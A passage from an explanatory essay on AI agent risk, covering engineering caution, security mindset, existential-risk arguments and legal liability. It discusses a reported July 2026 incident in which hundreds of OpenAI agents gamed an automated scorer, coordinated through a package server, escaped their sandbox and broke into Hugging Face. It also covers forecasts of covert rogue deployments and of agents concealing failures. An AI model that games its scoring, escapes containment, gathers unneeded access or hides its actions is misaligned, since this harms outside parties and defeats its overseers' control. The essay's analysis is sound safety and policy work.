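Counting separate failures would still have given a poor forecast of the scale. Suppose OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into another company on its own. The chance that at least one would do so is

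1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000,

or about 95%, and the expected number is three. In July one agent's success drew in about 700. A forecast based on isolated agents might therefore have been right about the first break-in and wrong about the number of attackers by a factor of more than 200. The method of Jones and colleagues treats each query separately, so using it for groups of agents would require running whole groups many times.

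Hundreds of agents pursued the same goal for days, which also doesn't look like a hot mess. Their behavior fits the qualification about bad scoring much better, because they were trying to get a score and OpenAI had rewarded cheating in earlier training. The message board may also have made the failure more consistent. Hägele and colleagues expect error correction to have this effect, and agents that read one another's findings could correct mistakes that would have stopped an agent working alone.

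Agents with different tasks all gathered credentials and access along the way, as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument predicts for almost any goal. But they seem to have done so for a narrow purpose, and the investigation found no evidence of a general drive for power. Little in the breach depended on an intelligence that people could not follow, which is Yampolskiy's concern. Investigators understood the agents' plans well enough once they read them, but nobody had read them in time.

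### Observations that would separate the positions

Yampolskiy denies only that people can predict every action, so his claim is compatible with almost any evidence about kinds, rates and outcomes. The others make competing predictions that researchers could test.

| What to observe | Result favouring one position | Result favouring another |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a new model's failures, published before its release and based on weaker models | The forecasts get the kind and rate roughly right for several generations, as Christiano would expect | Serious failures keep appearing without a smaller version first, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect |
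| What agents do with extra access after finishing a task | They give it up, even as they become more capable, which counts against Yudkowsky and Soares | They keep it and seek more as they become more capable, which counts for them |
| Many isolated reruns of a situation in which an agent did harm | Each run goes wrong in a different way, as Hägele and colleagues would expect of long tasks with sound scoring | The runs take different routes to the same end, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect |

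Researchers doing the reruns should compare outcomes rather than steps. Vingean uncertainty implies that an agent's steps will vary even when it reaches the same goal, so comparing steps would make a consistent agent look inconsistent. The July agents may have agreed only because they had read the same messages, so the agents in the reruns would also have to be isolated from one another.

A good record of forecasts would not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because they would expect it to break down once a system could gain by hiding its failures, which is when forecasts would matter most. Hidden failures would also weaken Christiano's view, because a small failure gives warning only if people can see it. The July agents tried to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to fool people. Cotra thinks they easily could have, and is not sure there will be another warning as clear. Researchers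 should therefore also measure how well agents conceal what they do, and trust a clean record less as agents get better at concealment.

In late August 2026, Cotra forecast that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. This is more specific than METR's forecast in May, which gave neither a date nor a probability. METR thinks it could repeat its assessment periodically. If it tests the companies' internal agents again in early 2027, it could find out whether they have gained the ability Cotra expected without waiting for them to use it. Cotra also said that the July breach felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, but there is no agreed scale for testing that.

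## Murphy's law and engineering caution

Engineers rarely know exactly how a machine will fail, so they also prepare for failures that nobody has forecast. This habit is best known through Murphy's law, usually worded as "if anything can go wrong, it will". The law is more sensible as a design rule than as a prediction. Designers who follow it assume that someone will eventually make any possible error, and they design the system so that the error cannot cause a disaster. The literal prediction is false, because most things that could go wrong on a given day do not, though people remember the days when they do.

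### The rocket-sled tests

In the late 1940s John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, was studying how much deceleration people can survive, often by riding a rocket-powered sled himself. In 1949 an Air Force engineer, Edward Murphy, supplied gauges to measure the force on the rider's harness. George Nichols, who had managed the tests for the Northrop company, recalled in an interview for Spark's *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 2 of 4)* (2003) that each gauge could be wired two ways, that somebody had wired all four the wrong way, and that the test therefore recorded nothing. Murphy blamed his assistant: "If that guy has any way of making a mistake, he will." The team shortened this to "If it can happen, it will happen" and named it after Murphy.

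Almost every detail of the story is disputed. In a radio interview described in Spark's *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 4 of 4)*, Murphy credited Stapp with the name and took some of the blame, because he had not told the gauge makers that the gauges must face one way. He remembered six gauges and Stapp on the sled, while Nichols remembered four gauges and a chimpanzee. Stapp supposedly made the law public at a press conference, but *Murphy's Law* (2022), an article on the history of the phrase, reports that no researcher has found evidence of one. The first certain use of the name in print dates from May 1951, when the psychologist Anne Roe quoted a physicist who had heard it from an architect. The name may therefore be older than the tests, and the idea certainly is, since Alfred Holt told British engineers in the 1870s that anything that can go wrong at sea generally does, sooner or later.

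Murphy's account of his own mistake best explains the engineering sense of the law. His drawings were accurate, but they allowed the part to be fitted in two ways, one of which was useless. By 1956 aviation safety magazines were printing a version for mechanics: "If an aircraft part can be installed incorrectly, someone will install it that way." The remedy is to change the part. The *Murphy's Law* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives the example of a two-pin plug that must be inserted a particular way round. A good designer makes the plug asymmetrical instead of labelling it "this way up".

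For the hosting company, correcting the outdated label in the settings file is like printing on the plug, while removing the maintenance agent's power to delete live data is like making the plug asymmetrical.

### Rare failures and many trials

Arithmetic gives the rule some of its force. If p is the chance that one job ends in disaster, the chance that it does not is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent jobs all escape is (1 − p)^n. So

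P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the maintenance agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting live data on each job. A manager who watches 100 jobs has a 99% chance of seeing no deletions. Over 10,000 jobs, the chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Over 50,000 jobs, it is more than 99%.

To keep the chance below 1% over 10,000 jobs, the company would need p to be about one in a million, which is very hard to establish by testing. After a series of tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that p is below roughly three divided by the number of tests, so it would need about three million tests without a failure. But if the agent has no means of deleting live data, p is zero however many jobs it does.

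The formula assumes that jobs fail independently. Suppose instead that the danger is a faulty update, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the agent and would make it delete data on every job. The expected number of deletions over 10,000 jobs is still one, but the chance of any deletion is now 0.01%, and a faulty update would cause all 10,000. Agents that run on the same model share its faults, so for them the formula probably overstates the chance of at least one failure and understates how many failures would occur together.

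### Failures that something is searching for

A larger problem with the formula is that it treats failures as random draws. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), an imagined conversation that Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an extreme example. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program may find one by searching.

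The security expert in the dialogue adds that, even without hostility, any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never considered. Examples include reinforcement learning and an agent that keeps trying until its task is done.

Suppose a sandbox has 10,000 possible ways out and only one is open. An agent that picks at random each time, with no memory of earlier attempts, has a 63% chance of finding the open one within 10,000 attempts. An agent that records which ones it has tried is certain to find it within the same number. If 700 agents split the 10,000 ways evenly, none of them needs more than 15 attempts, and agents that understand the system will try the most likely ways first.

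The July agents searched roughly like this, which helps explain how they found a new way out within hours of the restart. A failure rate measured while agents have no reason to look for a gap is a poor guide to what happens once they have a reason to.

### Safeguards that fail together

Nichols valued the law mainly because it made his team look for single points of failure and add redundancy, so that a backup could take over when a part broke. If three safeguards fail independently, each 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01³).

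Now suppose that some event defeats all three at once, and that it happens once in a thousand times. The chance of disaster becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

which is about a thousand times higher than before. Nearly all of the risk now comes from this common-cause failure. A fourth safeguard open to the same event would make almost no difference, whereas making the event half as likely would halve the risk.

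Reliability engineers often estimate the risk of safeguards failing together by assuming that a fixed share of each one's failures has a common cause. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, they will all fail together about one time in a thousand. Shared weaknesses also occur in systems whose owners have strong reasons to avoid them. In 2010, one hardware fault took about 50 US nuclear missiles offline for some 45 minutes, according to Inkstick's *Can You Hack a Nuke*.

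If one administrator's account controls the hosting company's confirmation step, permission limits and backups, an agent that obtains the account can defeat all three, so they are not separate layers of protection. In the July events, OpenAI's package server was a similar shared weakness because it undermined the agents' isolation both from the internet and from one another.

Extra layers can also create weaknesses. The expert in the dialogue considers a programmer who hides seven keys in seven places. Someone who has found two of them has probably discovered a way to read the whole disk, so the other five add little protection. The code that hides the fourth key may contain the fault that exposes the rest. Holt had similarly complained that steamship equipment meant for rare occasions seldom worked when the crew wanted it and distracted the engineer from essentials. Redundancy works better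 when the layers differ in kind. A copy of the database held by another company, under an account that the hosting company's agents have never used, gives better protection than a second copy on the same network.

### Security mindset

*The Security Mindset* (2008), by the computer-security specialist Bruce Schneier, describes the way of thinking that finds such weaknesses. Schneier recalls opening an ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send off for the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, while Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. He argues that security specialists think about how someone could make things fail, whereas good engineers think about how to make them work.

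Yudkowsky's dialogue divides this skill in two. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is finding the assumptions that a system's safety depends on and removing as many as possible. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, so they hide or encrypt it. But the computer must then keep the encryption key, which someone could also steal. A better programmer stores only the result of putting each password through a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer repeats the calculation and compares the results. The system no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file, though the programmer should still protect the file in case the calculation has a flaw.

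Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve fast enough to outrun its overseers, he answered that designers should not have to guess, and that they have built the wrong system if its safety depends on how fast it improves.

The dialogue also quotes Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* on faults that do no damage by themselves. Companies used to send emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming replies would go nowhere. Then a man registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out who might read the replies, or by deciding that mail should not go to an address it did not control.

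The first notes that agents left on OpenAI's package server were a harmless failure in this sense. They broke the condition that agents work alone, which would have been reason enough to stop the notes before anyone knew how the agents would use them.

Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, argues that the harder skill matters most when a system is so new that its builders have to invent their own good practices. Some readers think this skill is ordinary care taken further, not a separate skill. The advice to remove assumptions is sound in either case, but following it takes effort, and how much effort is justified depends on what happens if an assumption is wrong.

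### When the first failure is final

Yudkowsky and Soares think a wrong assumption about superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the problem as a gap between "before" and "after", in a passage Steven Adler quotes in his review. Before the gap, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After the gap, it could succeed if it tried, so methods that engineers have tested only before the gap must work "on the first try".

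One of their comparisons is with space probes. On Earth, engineers can only approximate the conditions of another planet, and they cannot bring a probe back for repair after launch. Adler mentions the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was software that mistook the jolt of the unfolding legs for a landing and switched off the engines too early. They could not confirm this, because the lander sent no data during its descent. NASA could try again, and a lander of related design reached Mars safely in 2008, but nobody could try again after an AI system had killed everyone.

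Nuclear reactors show how narrow the margin can be. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that cause, on average, k more atoms to split. The reaction dies away if k is 0.99, but grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations if k is 1.01. Reactor engineers know that the threshold is exactly 1 and can measure how close they are to it. Adler notes that nobody knows where the corresponding threshold is for AI, or has more than informal theories about when a system will behave dangerously.

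Adler argues that a plan to detect trouble early and switch the system off would need both the detection and the switch to work the first time. He is torn, though, because such a plan ought to add some protection, even if he would not want to bet everyone's lives on it.

It is hard to deny that nobody can correct an irrecoverable failure afterwards. Schneier makes a similar argument about technology in general in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*. Attackers tend to be ahead of defenders, and societies have survived this, but they would not survive it once a single attack could do irrecoverable harm. People still dispute whether AI developers are approaching the point where a failure would be irrecoverable, and whether conditions beyond that point would be so different that earlier tests are of little use.

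### Whether a trained model is an adversary

AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose object to treating the model as an attacker. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they point out that developers have far more power over a model than anyone has over a person. Developers can read and change every weight, run the model in any situation at little cost, and train it with an algorithm that adjusts all its weights towards the behaviour they reward.

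Pope had argued earlier that year that computer security is a bad model for AI alignment. A bank's network has enemies because strangers want the money, but a model in training contains no enemy unless training creates one, which developers try to avoid. Most people who attack models are users. When a user talks a model into breaking its developer's rules, the model is being too obedient to the user, which is little evidence that it is pursuing its own plans. If Pope and Belrose are right, developers who assume a hostile model will spend effort containing an enemy that they could more easily have avoided creating.

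Their critics reply that someone can be able to change every weight without knowing which ones to change. In blind audits, tools for reading a model's internal activity did little to help an AI investigator find implanted behaviours, which gives the critics some support. The more basic reply, from Yudkowsky's dialogue, is that a search can find gaps without any hostility behind it.

The July breach gives some support to each side. OpenAI did not set out to build agents hostile to Hugging Face, and the agents do not seem to have been hostile to it. They got through one safeguard after another just by trying to find out how a scorer worked. OpenAI also had complete access to the model's weights throughout, but this did not prevent the attack. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a model will bypass safeguards only if someone has made it hostile.

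But these agents had unusual tasks, and earlier training had rewarded similar conduct. Pope and Belrose would expect roughly this result, since training produced the behaviour it rewarded. Such conduct was also far rarer when OpenAI tested a model with the software and instructions from its products. The breach is therefore good evidence that developers can create an adversary by accident, but only weak evidence that this usually happens.

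### Learning from failures

Most technologies became safe through failure and correction. In the United States, road deaths fell from about 11 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1940 to about 1.5 in 2000, as engineers studied crashes and changed the cars and roads. Stapp contributed by using his sled tests to campaign for seat belts and by running some of the first crash tests with dummies. If carmakers had waited until they could rule out every fatal design, they would have built no cars and had no crashes to learn from.

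Yudkowsky and Soares accept all this for other technologies. Their critics think it could hold for AI too, because the conditions in which mistakes are fatal may differ from those in which they are harmless and still be alike in the ways that matter. A comment quoted under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too. Anyone who argues that the conditions differ therefore also has to show that the difference would defeat a method that had worked so far.

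Unlike an ordinary machine, a capable AI system could behave well until it recognised a chance to misbehave. How much this worries people depends partly on how fast they expect capabilities to grow. In a discussion of *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, one participant on MIRI's side conceded that slow progress would give safety research a better chance, and that developers might have several years with systems of nearly human ability before anything stronger, but still doubted that researchers would make the necessary breakthroughs in that time.

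The events at OpenAI were recoverable, so they cannot settle whether an irrecoverable failure would come without warning. They are evidence of how well developers use a second attempt. OpenAI got a second attempt in early July, but it repaired its server without addressing the agents' communication or their reasons for looking for a way out, and they broke out again. Trial and error made cars safer because investigators could usually find out why people had died. It works much less well when developers misdiagnose a failure or resume before they have diagnosed it.

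### The price of caution

A different objection applies even if the danger is real. Someone who judges each option by its worst conceivable outcome cannot choose between options that all have a terrible one. If the hosting company lets the agent run, the agent may delete a live database. If the company switches the agent off, the storage may fill up and the database may fail anyway. If the company puts a person in charge, a tired engineer may type the wrong name. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument about the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He wrote that the principle, taken literally, forbids every course of action, including precaution, because regulation and delay carry risks too.

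Delay causes harm that worst-case reasoning leaves out. If an AI system would have helped doctors find a treatment, delaying the system by a year means patients go without that treatment for another year. People tend to overlook these losses because nobody can point to a particular person who would have lived.

A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* who had worked in fraud prevention wrote that large firms knowingly accept imperfect defences. They lose a small share of revenue to fraud each year and decline to buy the elaborate protection that security experts would like, because it would cost more than it saved. This is reasonable as long as losses stay at about the same level, but the commenter noted that a hundredfold increase would put such a firm out of business.

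Adler answers by arguing from a probability instead of the worst case. He is not sure that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but he thinks even a 1% or 2% chance of everybody dying is far too high to tolerate if people can do something about it. Using a probability avoids Sunstein's objection because it allows options to be compared, but it also makes the conclusion depend on the estimate. The same reasoning would justify much less if the chance were one in a billion, and there is no estimation method that both sides accept.

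### How engineers keep caution within bounds

Engineers in other fields have had to decide which precautions are worth taking, and they rely on a few standard methods. In failure mode and effects analysis, for which the US military issued a procedure in 1949, a team lists the parts of a system and the ways each could fail, and then works out what would follow. In a common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it would be to detect in time, and multiplies the scores. For the maintenance agent, with invented scores, part of the result might be:

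| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes a live database for an old copy | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Agent sends customers the same warning twice | 2 | 8 | 3 | 48 |
| Agent destroys every customer's data and the backups | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |

Multiplying the risk scores can rank a nuisance above a catastrophe. The scores only show order, so an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4, and their product has no clear meaning. For reasons like these, the car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the product with a table that gives the most weight to severity.

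The method has two further weaknesses that matter for AI agents. First, it considers failures one at a time, so a team can easily miss an event that defeats several safeguards together. Engineers often add a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. Second, a team can list only the failures it thinks of, and an agent that searches may find others. The team can partly address this by assuming that some unlisted route exists and asking what the agent could reach through it, which doesn't require predicting the route.

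Safety margins protect against errors in engineers' estimates. According to an account quoted by Defense Media Network, the designers of Stapp's sled meant it to withstand 100 times the force of gravity (100 G), with a safety factor of 50%. Stapp's rides reached about 40 G, so he would still have been safe if the designers had misjudged the strength of a weld by a third.

Safety margins are harder to apply to containing an agent than to building a structure. A beam carrying half of its maximum load could carry twice as much before breaking, but a network with one undiscovered flaw has no comparable margin, because an agent either finds the flaw or does not. A developer can allow for some error in its estimate of a model's ability by testing its safeguards against attackers more capable than the model. But the developer has no unit for measuring that margin, and the test attackers may miss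 a flaw that a weaker model finds by chance.

The principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" comes from British law, and its leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, also dates from 1949. After a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner, the Court of Appeal had to decide how far the mine's owner should have gone to prevent it. The judges weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The test deliberately favours safety, because an employer may omit a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

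The hosting company could use the same reasoning. Suppose it expects one deletion a year, costing $200,000. A confirmation step that prevents 90% of deletions saves $180,000 a year and costs $30,000 in staff time, so the company should have it. A second reviewer who catches 90% of the remainder would save only another $18,000 and cost $150,000, about eight times the benefit. Whether eight times is "gross" is a matter of judgement and should depend on what is at stake. If the databases held hospital records, the answer might well be different.

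In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is generally unacceptable, whatever the benefits, and that a risk below about 1 in a million needs little further attention. Between these limits, whoever is responsible for the risk must keep reducing it until any further step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

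Adler's lower figure, a 1% chance of everyone's death, fails this test. Spread evenly over 50 years, it is a risk of about 2 in 10,000 a year for each person, twice the limit. The regulator is also stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. If the chance over 50 years were one in a million, each person's yearly risk would be far below the level that needs attention, but few people would judge human extinction by the risk to each individual. Regulators usually estimate such risks from records of past accidents or from tests of the parts that would have to fail. For an irrecoverable loss of control, they have no past cases and do not yet know which tests would predict one.

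## Who is responsible and who is liable

When precautions fail, someone has to answer for the harm, but some philosophers doubt that anyone can deserve blame for what a learning machine does. Victims can usually find a company to sue, but they have to fit the machine's behavior into rules that lawmakers wrote with human choices in mind.

### The alleged responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and foresee what it will do. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes its behaviour in the factory, so the maker meets both conditions. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it encounters later, so its maker and operator may both lack the control and foresight needed to deserve blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody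 is responsible for some of what they do.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose badly, which would make it hard to blame them. The officer who sent it is also hard to blame, because he did not pick the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

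Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders control whether an autonomous weapon does harm because they command it, even though they do not make its choices. The July breach supports this reply. By 5 July OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken over the package server, and they controlled whether the evaluation restarted. The staff seem to have met Matthias's two conditions for that decision, even if no one met them for any single act by an agent.

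The reply is weaker for a first failure that came without warning. If everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as after a lightning strike. It isn't obvious that this leaves a moral problem, so long as the victims get an explanation and compensation.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate these needs in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The examples here are invented.

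| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Every employee acted reasonably on the information they had |
| Moral accountability | Someone who understands the system well enough to explain what it did | The developer's researchers cannot tell why an agent left its task |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A ministry relies on an agent whose records belong to a supplier |
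| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job and are able to do it | Nobody on call knows who may stop an evaluation |

Many of these gaps come from how organisations work rather than from machine learning. No single remedy closes all four. For example, a court can order a developer to pay compensation without anyone learning why the agent acted.

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that a sufficiently senior person could agree, before anyone deploys a weapon, to take responsibility for whatever it does. The worry is that agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person deserve it, and a company might choose someone expendable. But people can accept in advance a duty to explain what happened and to pay for the harm, just as insurers accept a duty to pay without having done anything wrong. The proposal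 therefore works much better for accountability and liability than for blame.

### A negligence claim against a developer

At a discussion of rogue agents organised by the Congressional Internet Caucus, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). The usual claim would be negligence. If Hugging Face brought such a claim against OpenAI, for example, it would generally have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognised injury.

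People ordinarily owe a duty of care to anyone their conduct puts at risk of physical harm. Hacking more often causes financial loss, and US courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost trade when a gas leak drove away their customers. Hugging Face would probably have to show damage to its property or a special relationship with OpenAI, so its claim could fail for lack of a duty of care, however careless OpenAI had been.

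Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. In his formula, omitting a precaution is careless if

B < PL,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a developer could delay an evaluation, at a cost of $2 million, until its agents can no longer message one another. Before any warning, it reasonably puts the chance of a break-in at another company at 1% and the loss at $50 million. The expected loss is $500,000, less than the cost of the delay, so going ahead is not careless. If agents then take over one of the developer's servers, and a reasonable developer would now put the chance at 20%, the expected loss rises to $10 million and the delay becomes obligatory. Even if the delay only halved the risk, it would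 reduce the expected loss by $5 million, which is still more than it costs. The case against OpenAI would therefore depend heavily on what its staff knew before the restart on 7 July.

Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic. They ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and there are few established practices for containing agents that they can use as a comparison. The formula is also less demanding than the British test of gross disproportion, because it lets a developer skip a precaution that costs slightly more than it saves.

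To prove causation, Hugging Face would have to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the breach. An estimate of the probability of necessity could help if investigators obtained it by testing that precaution. The court would hardly need to sort out the roles of 700 agents, because they all ran on OpenAI's systems. It would instead have to decide whether the breach would have happened if OpenAI had restarted the evaluation differently. OpenAI could reply that such persistent agents would have found another way out.

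A defendant can sometimes escape liability because someone else's independent choice came between its carelessness and the harm. That defence usually fails if the later act is the danger that called for precautions. An agent's decision to attack looks a little like an independent choice, but the sandbox was meant to stop agents from attacking outsiders, so the defence would probably fail.

Finally, Hugging Face would have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and an explosion burned him. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

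The outcome of a case may therefore depend on how specifically the attack is described. In November 2026, California's attorney general called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had called it a "warning shot" for the world and an unprecedented incident. Both can be right, because a swarm of 700 agents had no precedent, but unauthorised access to somebody's computers was a foreseeable result of running agents that had already broken into OpenAI's own.

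### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. The keeper of a tiger must pay for its attacks however strong the cage was. US courts apply similar rules to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants them to treat training and deploying advanced AI the same way. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he names the need to prove negligence as one of two main shortfalls in current law.

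Strict liability also changes how much of a risky activity companies undertake. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken every precaution worth its cost pays nothing for the remaining accidents, so it has no legal reason to run fewer dangerous evaluations. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents. The objection to strict liability is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their work. A hospital's patients may gain far more from an AI system than its developer earns, so making the developer pay for all the harm could discourage it from building a system that does more good than harm.

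Product liability in the United States is only partly strict. To show that a design was defective, a claimant often has to identify a reasonable alternative, so the parties still argue over much of what they would in a dispute about reasonable care. The law is also unsettled on when AI software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. The question is harder for the model behind most of the July attack because OpenAI had never released it to customers.

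European law is clearer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

The directive also eases the burden of proof. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of the manufacturer's evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes it caused the damage if that kind of defect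 typically causes such damage.

A separate rule applies when a case is so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, or its link to the damage, even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. A person injured by an AI agent would not need to trace its action back to particular training tasks, which even the developer may be unable to do. If nobody can determine the cause, the manufacturer bears much of the financial risk.

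But the directive would not help the bookkeeping firm or cover Hugging Face's losses, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. It also does not cover products already on the market before 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. The European Commission proposed a companion law to ease negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

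### Computer-crime law and intent

Computer-crime law fits a break-in better than product law does, but it usually requires intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Victims can also sue under the act, though it expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software.

A company normally has a criminal state of mind only through the people who act for it, so evidence that an agent knew it was out of bounds does not show that the company had one. Some of the July agents did know, but there is no evidence that any OpenAI employee wanted the attack. An investigator may therefore prove that a model was misaligned without helping prosecutors identify a guilty person.

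The first US appeal ruling on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) came in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its Comet browser's agent out of Amazon's shop, and in March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop. Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* explains that she relied on a 2016 decision that allowed a platform to shut out a company even when users had willingly shared their passwords with it.

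On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The ruling depended heavily on the route the data took, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. The user's browser communicated with Amazon. The agent sent screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers returned instructions but never contacted Amazon directly. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with Perplexity's help. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that it called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the judges also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because a broader reading could have made ordinary users criminals. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again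 Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

This ruling protects OpenAI less than it might seem to. The court limited its decision to the facts before it. No outside user directed the July agents, and they worked from OpenAI's own systems. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is most plausibly the person who used it. But the word "intentionally" remains an obstacle, since a tool's unwanted actions are poor evidence of what its owner intended.

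Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the mental element required for liability. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026, would make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* adds that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss. Taken literally, that wording would require courts to decide whether software can be reckless. Hawley's account in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* suggests that he means recklessness by the people who deploy it.

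Under a "reason to know" standard, failing to notice a danger would be enough to make a developer criminally liable, which is close to criminalising negligence. The standard would hardly matter for a company that measures its models' hacking ability, because it already knows what they can do. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the Hand formula could apply again.

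The bill had not become law by 18 November, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among the proposals for the coming session, alongside the CLAIM Act, a House bill that would also allow lawsuits over hacking by agents. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects them to struggle, partly because President Trump opposes measures that might hinder the industry.

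### The first lawsuits over the breach

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST relies on California's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone or something else to access it. That wording fits an attack by agents better than the CFAA's does. The Ninth Circuit interpreted the two statutes alike in the Perplexity case, but a federal court's interpretation of a California statute does not bind California courts.

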